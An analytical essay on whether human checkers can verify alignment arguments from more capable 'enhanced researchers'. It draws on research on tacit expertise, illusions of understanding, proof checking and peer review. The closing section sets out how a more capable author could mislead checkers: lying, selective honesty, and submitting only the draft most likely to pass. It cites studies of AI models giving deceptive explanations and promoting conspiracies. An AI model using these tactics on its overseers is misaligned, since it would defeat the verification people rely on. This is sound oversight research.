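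The evidence that giving reasons makes judgement worse is more mixed. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Students who only rated the jams agreed moderately well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. For those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler suggested that these students wrote down whichever reasons were easiest to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to match.

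That was a small study of people with no special training. A much larger joint replication, published by Alogna and colleagues in 2014, tested Schooler's related finding that describing a face makes it harder to recognise. People watched a film of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. Describing his face shortly before the line-up lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 when people described it straight after the film, about twenty minutes earlier. So putting tacit knowledge into words can interfere with it, at least for a while.

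On other tasks, explaining helps. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000) that giving reasons made people worse at judging how appealing advertisements were but better at estimating unknown quantities, where they could work towards an answer. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best, combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud made no difference to performance, while having to explain one's thinking improved it on average.

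Having to explain her reasoning would probably make an enhanced researcher better at deriving consequences, but it might make her worse at sensing which of ten ideas deserved a year of her time. That risk is more a reason to wait until she has chosen an idea and done the work before asking for her reasons than a reason not to ask.

### Experts who must justify themselves to outsiders

These experiments lasted minutes, and nobody's job depended on the answers. Institutions that demand explanations from experts do so for years and attach money to them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill claimed in her 2002 Reith Lectures, a series of BBC talks, that such demands can make people less honest. C. Thi Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, calls this the deception argument and fills in the steps that she left out. It runs roughly as follows:

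1. Transparency requires experts to state their reasons to outsiders.
2. Experts know that outsiders would misunderstand or reject some of their actual reasons.
3. Experts can act on those reasons and report different ones.
4. So they will often report different ones, and outsiders will have less reason to trust what they read.

O'Neill's own examples are mostly about candour. She mentions employers who write bland references because they know that others will read them. Nguyen is more concerned with reasons that outsiders can't grasp, and he thinks that the result can be worse than deception. His epistemic intrusion argument also has four steps:

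1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' actual reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. The experts therefore come under pressure to give justifications that non-experts can understand.
4. This pressure distorts what experts do, as well as what they say.

Nguyen relies mainly on step 2, and supports it in two ways. Some expert reasoning is fully explicit, but only another expert can assess it. One example is a statistician's judgement about whether a researcher has manipulated an analysis to get a significant result. Other reasoning is tacit. A skilled paediatrician can see at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs immediate attention, without working through a rule. If doctors could act only on what they could put into words, they would have to reason like beginners.

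The size of the distortion depends on how closely outsiders can check. Experts can invent reasons for the paperwork and carry on as before if the checks are loose, but if outsiders have their own data, experts must restrict themselves to actions that look good on it. Nguyen's example is the US National Endowment for the Arts, which Congress criticised for funding plays with poor box-office returns. The endowment could have responded by considering only plays that would sell reasonably well and choosing among them on artistic merit, or by starting to choose plays for their sales. Nguyen calls the first response *limitation* and the second *guidance*, and cites research on law schools as evidence that guidance happens. Administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most seemed to have adopted the rankings as their main goal.

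The same could happen to a group of enhanced researchers. Under limitation, they would use their full ability but publish only what checkers could rebuild, so other good work would never appear. Guidance would be worse, because they would start choosing problems whose answers would be easy to explain, and some good work would never be done. Neither response would make unsound arguments more likely to pass the check.

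Nguyen's cases involve harsher demands than a legibility requirement needs to make. They mostly concern simple numbers imposed by people with little time and no training in the field, and he expects transparency towards fellow experts to do less damage. Checkers would be trained alignment researchers with months to examine the work. But if the ability gap is large enough, they may be little better able to judge an enhanced researcher's reasoning than a member of Congress is to judge a theatre critic's.

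Nguyen concedes that experts rely on the same intuitive judgement where "bias lives and corruption thrives", and that transparency curbs expertise, bias and corruption together. He still thinks transparency is worth the harm to expertise when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. With enhanced researchers, the stakes would be as high as they can be. It is disputed how likely they would be to abuse trust, but even an honest researcher can have a bias she doesn't know about, and it would be harder to detect if she didn't explain her judgements.

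### Finding a result and justifying it

A good reply to much of this is that checkers don't need to know how a researcher came to believe something if she can give them a separate argument that it is true. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, how someone arrives at an idea, from the *context of justification*, how the idea stands up once it exists. An argument that a researcher made up afterwards is a poor guide to how she was thinking, but it may still be a good argument. On this view, an invented justification is a problem only if the argument is bad.

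The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the classic example. In January 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, he sent G. H. Hardy at Cambridge more than a hundred mathematical statements with almost no proofs. Hardy recognised some of them and proved others with more effort than he had expected. He could not work out a few of them at all, but he decided they must be true as well because nobody would have had the imagination to make them up.

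Hardy's judgement was one of taste, and it was reason enough to invite Ramanujan to Cambridge. Mathematicians rightly did not treat it as a proof. Some of what Ramanujan believed about prime numbers was wrong, because his methods would have worked only if the zeta function had no complex zeros, and it has infinitely many. His errors came from the same intuition as his discoveries, and he was no less confident of them. Proof separated the errors from the discoveries without anyone having to find out how his intuition worked.

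Proving Ramanujan's results took decades. He died in 1920 and left notebooks containing more than 3,000 results, mostly without proofs. Bruce Berndt, building on the work of earlier mathematicians, published proofs in five volumes between 1985 and 1998 and found that nearly all the results were correct. The delay did little harm in number theory. But if enhanced researchers produced results about AI as fast as Ramanujan did and checkers took as long to justify them, much of the work might arrive too late to use.

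### Choosing a direction

Mathematicians could eventually prove Ramanujan's results, but nobody can prove in advance that a line of research will succeed. This hardly matters when a single researcher follows her own taste. If she produces an argument that checkers can rebuild, they don't need to know why she chose the problem, and if she produces nothing, they have lost only her time. It matters more when she asks a whole field to move its money and people, or to abandon an approach that others believe in. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, have disagreed for many years about which approaches could work, and much of the disagreement seems to stem from what each finds plausible. A newcomer can't easily tell who is right, just as a Go novice can't when two masters argue about a position, though the masters could settle their argument by playing on.

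People can measure research taste without explaining it when they can test the choices it leads to. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research and development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI system wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn defined taste as efficiency, so a researcher who gets the same score as an expert with half the computing for experiments has twice the taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 relative to the best of at least two human experts on each task, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The score came from the results, so nobody had to reconstruct the model's reasons for choosing one experiment over another.

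Safety research often has no such score, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had to use experts' opinions in *TASTE*. They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to rate 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair that did not include that researcher.

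At first the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion they agreed 49 per cent of the time, and agreement rose to 68 per cent only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers agreed on 77 per cent of these.

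These figures probably understate how much experts can agree. The researchers sometimes rated work outside their own specialities, and one AI system had written and filtered all the proposals, which may have made them more alike than usual. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal for reading and discussion. But agreement doesn't show that the ratings were accurate, because ten people from the same small field could share a blind spot, and no one knows which proposals would have led to useful research.

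In 37 per cent of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, a researcher had misread the proposal, didn't know of earlier work, found the text confusing or was unsure what the question required. A clearer explanation might fix these problems. In 44 per cent, the researchers either had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease. They could state those differences, but doing so didn't provide evidence about who was right.

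AI models did worse than the researchers at predicting these preferences. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, and the others could not be distinguished from chance (50 per cent). Written instructions were of limited use. The models saw the guidelines that the human researchers had used, but they still dwelt on how well a proposal answered its question, which the guidelines advised against. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' preferences, some models improved and others didn't, and many picked up crude rules, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. These results are roughly what one would expect if the experts' taste were partly tacit, but they would also occur if the experts' preferences were partly noise.

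*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared the proposals they wrote with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. It may be easier to see from the literature where a field is heading than how to get there. Even a perfect score would only show that a model had predicted what researchers would do, which might not be what they should do.

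### Judging that an assumption is safe

Research taste can guide the choice of a direction without appearing in the final result, but an assumption accepted by taste stays in the argument. The earlier argument that an AI system was safe to run for a year started from two monitors' miss rates, which the company had measured against clumsy attacks. An enhanced researcher might judge, from long experience with such systems, that cleverer attacks would fool the monitors no more often. She could be right, but every later step depends on that judgement, and she has no separate proof of it.

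Checkers can rebuild the whole argument without learning whether the researcher's judgements are any good. Suppose a safety argument needs six independent assumptions that nobody can test, and the researcher thinks each is 98 per cent likely to be true. By her estimate, the probability that all six hold is $0.98^6$, or about 89 per cent. If her taste is a little worse than she believes, and each assumption is only 90 per cent likely, the probability is $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent. The steps are identical in both cases, so a checker who starts from the assumptions will find them equally easy to reconstruct.

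Greater intelligence might not much improve an enhanced researcher's taste in assumptions. Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled intuition in firefighters and others, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition deserves trust only where a situation contains reliable cues and the person has had long enough to learn them from feedback, and that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether those conditions hold. An enhanced researcher might learn faster from whatever feedback exists, and taste formed on today's AI systems may partly carry over to stronger ones. But she would have no more experience of superintelligence than anyone else, so a good record on other problems would be only indirect evidence that her intuitions about it deserve trust.

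Some of these assumptions don't have to rest on taste. The company could have skilled people attack the monitors and measure the miss rates again, or the researcher could look for an argument that holds even if the monitors miss ten times as many attacks. Where neither is possible, she can at least say that a premise is a hunch and describe the experience behind it, much as Muehlhauser asks writers to do. She should also say how often similar hunches have been right, if she knows. Checkers can then accept every step and still give the conclusion no more weight than the hunch deserves, which may be very little if nobody has been able to test a similar one.

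## The difference between understanding an argument and verifying it

A checker who has rebuilt an argument will probably say that he now understands it, and the people who asked him to check it may take that as approval. But he can understand the argument thoroughly without knowing whether it is sound, which is what they wanted to find out. He might also be able to establish that without understanding much of the argument.

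### Understanding a false theory and checking a sum

According to the philosopher Alison Hills in *Understanding Why* (2016), someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also work from the reason to the conclusion and from the conclusion back to the reason, and do the same in similar but not identical cases. A student who has only memorised a proof can recite it but gets stuck when the problem changes slightly.

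Chemists who believed in phlogiston could use their theory to explain familiar facts and extend it to new ones. They held that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. A candle in a sealed jar goes out, they said, because the air can hold no more phlogiston, and charcoal leaves little ash because it is nearly all phlogiston. When Joseph Priestley produced a gas in 1774 in which candles burned far more brightly than usual, he could explain it as air without its phlogiston, which had more room to take some in. But phlogiston doesn't exist, and the gas was oxygen, which burning things take up.

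Hills would deny that Priestley understood why candles burn, because his explanation was false and she holds that understanding why something is so requires a true one. That is a sensible use of the word, but it doesn't help a checker, since Priestley had no way to feel the difference between understanding why candles burn and only seeming to. He did understand the phlogiston theory, and a checker can understand an unsound argument in the same way.

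Verification depends on which errors a procedure would catch, and the person carrying it out may not understand why it works. Schoolchildren used to check multiplication by "casting out nines", which meant adding the digits of each number until only one digit was left. To check that 47 × 86 = 4,042, a child reduces 47 to 2 and 86 to 5, then multiplies them to get 10, which reduces to 1. The answer, 4,042, also reduces to 1, so it passes. A child can do this without knowing why it works. A wrong answer passes only if it is off by a multiple of nine, so about one random mistake in nine gets through. Correct answers always pass, so the ratio of their pass rate to that of random wrong answers is about 9.

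However, swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so if the child writes 4,402 by mistake, the check will never catch it. The ratio for such mistakes is 1. A procedure can therefore be good at catching one kind of error while missing another entirely, and people need to know which kinds a reconstruction tends to catch before they rely on it.

Even a great mathematician can get an answer right without understanding it. In the 1690s Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that the first was most likely (the chances are about 67, 62 and 60 per cent), but his explanation in words was wrong, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026). Applying his explanation to slightly different versions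 of the problem would have given wrong answers.

Newton's mistake is a reason to want understanding as well as verification. *Epistemic Value of Proof* even argues that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. People who rely on a safety argument have a more practical reason to understand it, because the AI system they run will differ somewhat from the one in the argument, and they will need to know which differences matter. But if nobody has verified the argument, understanding it may only make them better at applying a mistake.

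### How a feeling ends an inquiry

People usually judge whether they understand something by whether they feel that they do. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher of science J. D. Trout called this feeling the *sense of understanding* and argued that it is a poor guide to an explanation's quality. The feeling can accompany a false explanation and be absent from a correct one. Trout traced it partly to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we could have predicted it.

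Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, turns this gap into an argument about how people can be led astray:

1. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need some sign that they have thought about a matter enough.
2. One sign they use is a feeling of clarity, which normally accompanies understanding.
3. The feeling can also occur without understanding.
4. So anyone who can produce the feeling can get people to stop looking before they find the flaws.
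5. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can produce it more easily, because he is free to choose whatever will feel clearest.

For step 2, Nguyen cites experiments in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or printed in a more legible typeface. He admits that his larger claim is so far only a plausible hypothesis. The feeling he describes also involves more than ease of reading. Scattered facts suddenly seem to fit together, and afterwards the believer can quickly explain new ones. Conspiracy theories offer both pleasures, and a flat-earther told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable". The flat-earther could probably have explained his theory in his own words and extended it to new cases, as Hills requires, so he would probably have passed her test even though the theory is false.

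Nguyen compares a manipulator's work to building a Potemkin village, where façades are enough as long as nobody tries to enter the houses. A true theory has to fit awkward facts. An accurate account of when an AI system is safe might need a dozen exceptions, while a false one could leave them out and be much more satisfying to read.

An enhanced researcher could produce false clarity without meaning to. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen points out that a food company can end up making junk food simply by trying recipes and keeping whatever sells. Similarly, a researcher might redraft an argument until her colleagues stop looking puzzled. Some of her changes will improve the argument and others will only make it easier to accept, but she can't tell which are which if she judges each draft by how puzzled her readers look.

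The feeling of clarity is still useful in ordinary life. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that ease of thinking is a good guide to truth when most of the statements people encounter are true. That condition may not hold in alignment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people who think they have a solution almost never do, then most of the proposals that felt clear to someone were wrong.

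Trout advised ignoring the feeling of understanding and looking at whether a theory makes good predictions. Nguyen replies that this suits people with unlimited time, though he allows that it may be right for long projects in science and philosophy. Checking an alignment argument is such a project, and a checker who has a year can keep working after everything seems clear. But the checker can't just judge the argument by its predictions, because the most important ones concern systems that nobody can safely test, so he needs some other way to decide when he has done enough.

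### Easy texts and long explanations

Experiments on readers support the claim that clarity raises confidence faster than it improves judgement. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read real articles about scientific claims, some written for the general public and others for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them after reading the popular articles than after reading the expert ones. They call this the *easiness effect*. In earlier experiments, reported in *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), Scharrer and colleagues also found that laypeople relied more on their own judgement when a science text was simpler.

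Popular articles differ from technical ones in other ways, such as leaving out caveats, so the 2017 study can't isolate ease of reading. The laypeople could also have consulted experts, and their mistake was forgetting that they needed to. Checkers, however, are themselves the experts, and the only people better placed to judge the argument may be other enhanced researchers. A legibility requirement encourages simple writing, but a checker reading an argument full of unexplained terms can at least see how much he doesn't know.

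The length of an explanation also affects readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 American adults to estimate the chance that each answer an AI model had given to a multiple-choice or trivia question was right. Between 50 and 63 per cent of the answers in the pools were correct, depending on the model, so there were many wrong answers to detect.

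With the models' ordinary explanations, readers given one right and one wrong answer rated the right one as more likely about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically ran from 64 to 115 words and short ones from 24 to 34, while some readers saw only a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made readers more confident in right and wrong answers alike, but no better at telling them apart. Readers scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with only the bare statement, a difference too small to mean anything.

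Readers distinguished better between right and wrong answers when Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where a model's stated confidence matched its internal probability. This supports Muehlhauser's advice to state one's confidence in each claim. But the advice works only if the writer's confidence is a good guide to what is true, and an enhanced researcher with a mistaken intuition about superintelligence would sincerely report high confidence in a false claim.

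These readers were very different from a trained checker. Judging by their pay, those with multiple-choice questions spent about a minute on each, and they mostly didn't know the subject. When they overruled a model, their answers were right 33 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for the model's. Someone who knows the field can compare an explanation with what he already knows, but these readers could not. A trained checker comes closest to their position when he reads a new idea on which only the author has any expertise, and a longer explanation might then also reassure him more than it should.

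### Rebuilding as a cure for false understanding

All of these people were reading someone else's explanation. A legibility requirement is more demanding because the checker must produce the argument himself. *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, provides the best evidence that this helps.

Rozenblit and Keil taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal account of how the thing worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again after trying to explain, their scores were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory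 depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People probably overestimate their understanding partly because they confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants instructions for pairing it rather than a lesson on radio waves. Similarly, a checker who knows exactly what a safety method is meant to achieve may feel that he knows why it would succeed.

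Training doesn't remove the illusion. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found it in experts as well as novices. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Keil reported that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subjects, apparently because they didn't realise how much they had forgotten. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists have the illusion too. Their example is linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), which they say most scientists use and wrongly believe they understand. Another common illusion they list is a listener's belief that the person explaining something understands it well.

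So the rule requires something that tends to reduce checkers' false confidence, provided it asks for the right kind of explanation. Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested this on political policies in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). People felt they understood a policy less after explaining in detail how it would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting it. The study also reported that explaining made people's opinions more moderate, but Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio failed to replicate that result in three attempts in 2021. A checker who lists good reasons for a conclusion has therefore done much less to test their understanding than one who has written out how each step produces the next.

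People can lose confidence without finding a gap, though. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that people also lower their rating of how well they understand one thing after trying to explain something unrelated, so some of the effect may be general humility. A humbler checker will be less likely to accept any argument, sound or unsound, and if both pass rates fall in proportion, the ratio between them stays the same.

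A more basic limit is that people can clearly explain a theory that is wrong. Rozenblit and Keil's volunteers lost confidence because they tried to write an explanation and found that they didn't have one. Priestley did have one, so if someone had asked him to write out step by step how a candle burns, he would have done it fluently and probably felt surer than before.

### When rebuilding makes a belief stick

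In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case studies suggesting either that firefighters who like taking risks are better at their jobs or that they are worse. They asked some of the people to write an explanation of the connection, then told everyone that the case studies were made up. Many people went on believing in the connection anyway. The results suggested that constructing an explanation was part of the reason, because it gave people grounds for the belief that didn't depend on the case studies.

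A checker who rebuilds an argument finds each step himself, which makes the argument feel familiar and may also make it feel partly his. People tend to overvalue what they have made. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) found that people who had assembled a plain storage box offered 78 cents for it on average, while people who received the same box ready-made offered 48 cents. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish what they were building. An alignment argument is very different from a storage box, but a checker who spends a year rebuilding an argument would probably become at least as attached to it as people did to a box they assembled in a few minutes.

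Together these studies suggest that trying to explain something lowers confidence when the attempt fails and can raise it when the attempt succeeds. This is a problem if flawed arguments can be rebuilt as well as sound ones, because a checker who rebuilds a flawed argument ends up more committed to it than a casual reader would be, and is probably harder to talk out of it.

Reconstruction also gives only partial protection from Nguyen's problem. It keeps the checker from accepting a whole argument just because it seems clear, since the rule requires him to work through every step. But he can't divide steps into smaller ones forever. At some point he decides that a step is obvious, usually because it feels clear, and stops checking it. In the monitor argument, he might well accept the multiplication of the two miss rates this way.

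A partial remedy is to build the opposite case too. Anderson found in *Inoculation and Counterexplanation* (1982) that people held on to a discredited belief less firmly if they had also explained how the reverse could be true. After rebuilding an argument that an AI system was safe, a checker could spend as long trying to show that it would be dangerous. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, in which researchers commit to their tests before they see the results, and formal models, which force them to state their assumptions exactly. A checker could likewise write down at the start what would make him reject the argument, before he becomes attached to it. Neither remedy helps with an error that he would not recognise if he saw it.

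### Students and mathematicians judging proofs

Studies of people judging proofs come closer to the checker's task, because participants must decide whether an argument works and the experimenters know the answer. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight mathematics students four short arguments for the simple theorem that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, then so is the number. Other students had written the arguments in an earlier year, and only one of the four was a correct proof.

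On first reading, 46 per cent of the students' verdicts were right. They did worst on an argument that proved the theorem backwards. It assumed what was to be proved, that the number was a multiple of 3, and went on to show that the square was a multiple of 3. Only two of the eight students rejected it at first. One student called it the easiest for her to understand, and took it for a proof. She was right that it was easy to understand. The last line named the wrong quantity as the multiple of 3, which was probably a slip. Every other line after the initial assumption followed, and the result apparently intended was true, but it was the converse of the theorem.

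When the interviewer asked the students how they read proofs, they said they went slowly, checked that each step followed and tried examples, though few had tried any. They mostly caught small slips in notation and missed faults in the overall structure. Other checkers' accounts of how carefully they worked may be equally unreliable.

The students' verdicts improved a great deal over the interviews, which lasted about an hour each, and by the end 81 per cent were right. The number who accepted the correct proof rose from five of the eight students to all eight, while acceptances of the three faulty arguments fell from 8 out of 24 to 6. The acceptance rate for the correct proof therefore went from about 1.9 times the rate for the faulty arguments to 4 times. Most of the gain came from unsure students recognising the correct proof, and 6 of the 14 final acceptances were still mistakes.

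These ratios are very rough because the study had only eight students and one sound proof. The interviewer was also the students' teacher. She never told them which arguments were proofs, but she kept asking questions, some of which drew their attention to parts they had skipped. So the study suggests that extra time can help when a knowledgeable person is asking the questions. If the author is the only person who knows enough to ask them, the checkers face the coaching problem again.

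Before showing the students any arguments, the interviewer had asked them to prove the theorem themselves. Two managed it, and they were the only ones to point out that the backwards argument proved the converse. This is the most direct evidence for rebuilding, although the two may have been better mathematicians. Rebuilding gave one of them a good idea of what a proof needed, but it also led her to misread a different argument, in which she thought she saw a mistake from her own first attempt.

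In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight professional mathematicians check proofs. They sometimes used reconstruction, building rigorous proofs of their own, but at other times they reasoned informally or tried examples. An example can catch an error that a reconstruction repeats, because the checker tests the claim against a case rather than against their own reasoning. Someone checking an alignment argument could at least try simplified cases, such as two monitors that always miss the same actions.

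Experts can disagree about whether a proof is valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

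The mathematicians who accepted the proof may have seen the same gap and thought it too minor to matter, rather than being stubborn or missing something. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) found that 94 mathematicians strongly agreed about ordinary proofs by standard methods but split over one proof that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. The mathematicians knew that colleagues might judge these two proofs differently.

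Alignment arguments would be much more like the unusual cases, since no standard methods exist yet. If a panel of checkers disagrees, more discussion may not resolve the disagreement, because they could agree about every step and still differ on how large a gap they can tolerate. They would do better to agree on a tolerable gap before they see the argument, and to avoid learning who wrote it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports that when nine mathematicians judged six arguments, their verdicts on identical arguments depended partly on whether they thought the author was a mathematician or an undergraduate.

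### Planted errors in research papers

Few conclusions about AI will come as a proof, so reviewers of ordinary research are another comparison. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyses a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper.

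On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and 3 in the third. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40 per cent of the others did.

These reviewers missed about 70 per cent of major flaws, compared with the 30 per cent of fatal flaws that each reader missed in the earlier calculation about shared blind spots. If five such reviewers independently checked an argument with just one flaw, of average difficulty, there would be a 17 per cent chance that they all missed it. As with the separately written programs, the true figure would be higher, because the errors clearly weren't equally hard to see.

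Some of the reviewers had a full day of face-to-face teaching and others received a self-study package, but training barely helped. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine, while untrained ones found 2.7. It looked at ten trials in all and concluded that training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews.

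These reviewers were qualified and should have known these kinds of error, so the trial shows that expertise alone is not enough to catch errors. It is much weaker evidence about what experts can do when they try hard. The reviewers were unpaid, knew that the papers belonged to a study, and had no reason to worry about the consequences of a mistake. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports an average review time of about 117 minutes with training and 109 without. People checking an alignment argument would have months and every reason to be careful. A reviewer can also write a sensible report without reconstructing any of the paper's reasoning, but the legibility requirement would not let a checker approve an argument that way.

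The trial's method may be more useful than its numbers. Whoever runs the check could mix arguments with planted flaws in with the real ones, without telling the checkers which are which, then compare how often the flawed arguments pass with how often sound arguments of similar difficulty do. This would test whether reconstruction was working as verification, at least for those flaws, without relying on how well anyone felt they understood the arguments.

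Unenhanced people can plant only the flaws they can think of, which are presumably the ones checkers are best at finding. Enhanced researchers could plant subtler flaws and reveal them afterwards. Checkers who had missed a flaw might well be able to confirm it once someone pointed it out, so they would not have to take the score on trust. But researchers can't plant flaws they don't know about, and checkers couldn't use their score on planted flaws to work out how often they miss the unknown ones.

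## How a more capable arguer can win assent to a false conclusion

An author decides which arguments to show her checkers and how to present them. Her choices can leave the checkers facing the errors they are worst at finding, even if she doesn't intend it. An experimenter who plants errors can avoid this by choosing them without regard to which ones reviewers tend to notice.

### Lying, selective honesty and sincere error

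An author can lead a checker to a false conclusion in three ways. She *lies* if she says something she believes is false. She is *selectively honest* if she says only true things but chooses them to support a conclusion she doesn't believe. She makes a *sincere error* if she believes the conclusion and all her reasons for it, but the conclusion is false.

The earlier argument concluded that an AI system is safe to run for a year because two monitors each miss only 1 in 100 harmful actions. The checker would receive the same five lines whether the author was lying, selectively honest or sincere. A liar might invent the miss rates. A selectively honest author might report the true rates but leave out a test in which both monitors missed the same actions. A sincere author might multiply the rates because it has never occurred to her that the misses could overlap.

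Lies can change people's minds even when they have just formed their own opinion. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate how true 20 news headlines were, from 1 to 5. An AI system then told them whether each headline was true, sometimes wrongly, and they could change their rating. Wrong verdicts without reasons lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. When the system added a reason, written by the early language model GPT-3, belief fell by another 0.72 points. For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32.

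The false explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already lean towards the right answer have more room to move towards the wrong one. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind had no clear protection. However, explanations were less persuasive when their reasons didn't support their verdicts, so readers were somewhat sensitive to bad logic. Independent reconstruction should be much better at catching it, but a liar can put the falsehood in the premises instead.

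Checking every statement of fact would stop most liars, but an author could still mislead readers by choosing which true facts to present. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI model. When the experimenters told GPT-4o to argue for the theory and allowed it to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points, although fact-checks rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

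Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its effect. A few false claims slipped in despite the instruction, but belief rose by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. Costello and colleagues distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion. A checker who verifies an argument one statement at a time tests local truth and may never ask what the author left out.

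When people are misled by lies or selective honesty, at least someone knows better. In the experiments where the model could lie, a second conversation that corrected its false claims brought belief below its starting point. Nobody can correct a sincere error this way until someone finds it. The usual defences against dishonesty don't help either. An institution can select people of good character, punish fraud and question authors about their motives, but an enhanced researcher could satisfy it on every count and still be wrong, and her obvious honesty would probably make her more convincing.

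### Choosing the draft that passes

Suppose checkers miss a fatal flaw only 5 per cent of the time, which is far better than the medical reviewers managed. An author with one flawed draft has a 5 per cent chance of getting it past them. If she has 100 drafts, each with a different flaw, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

On average, five of the hundred would pass. An author who can predict which ones will pass will submit one of those and discard the rest. She doesn't need to say anything false, because an argument can fail through an omission or a step that doesn't follow.

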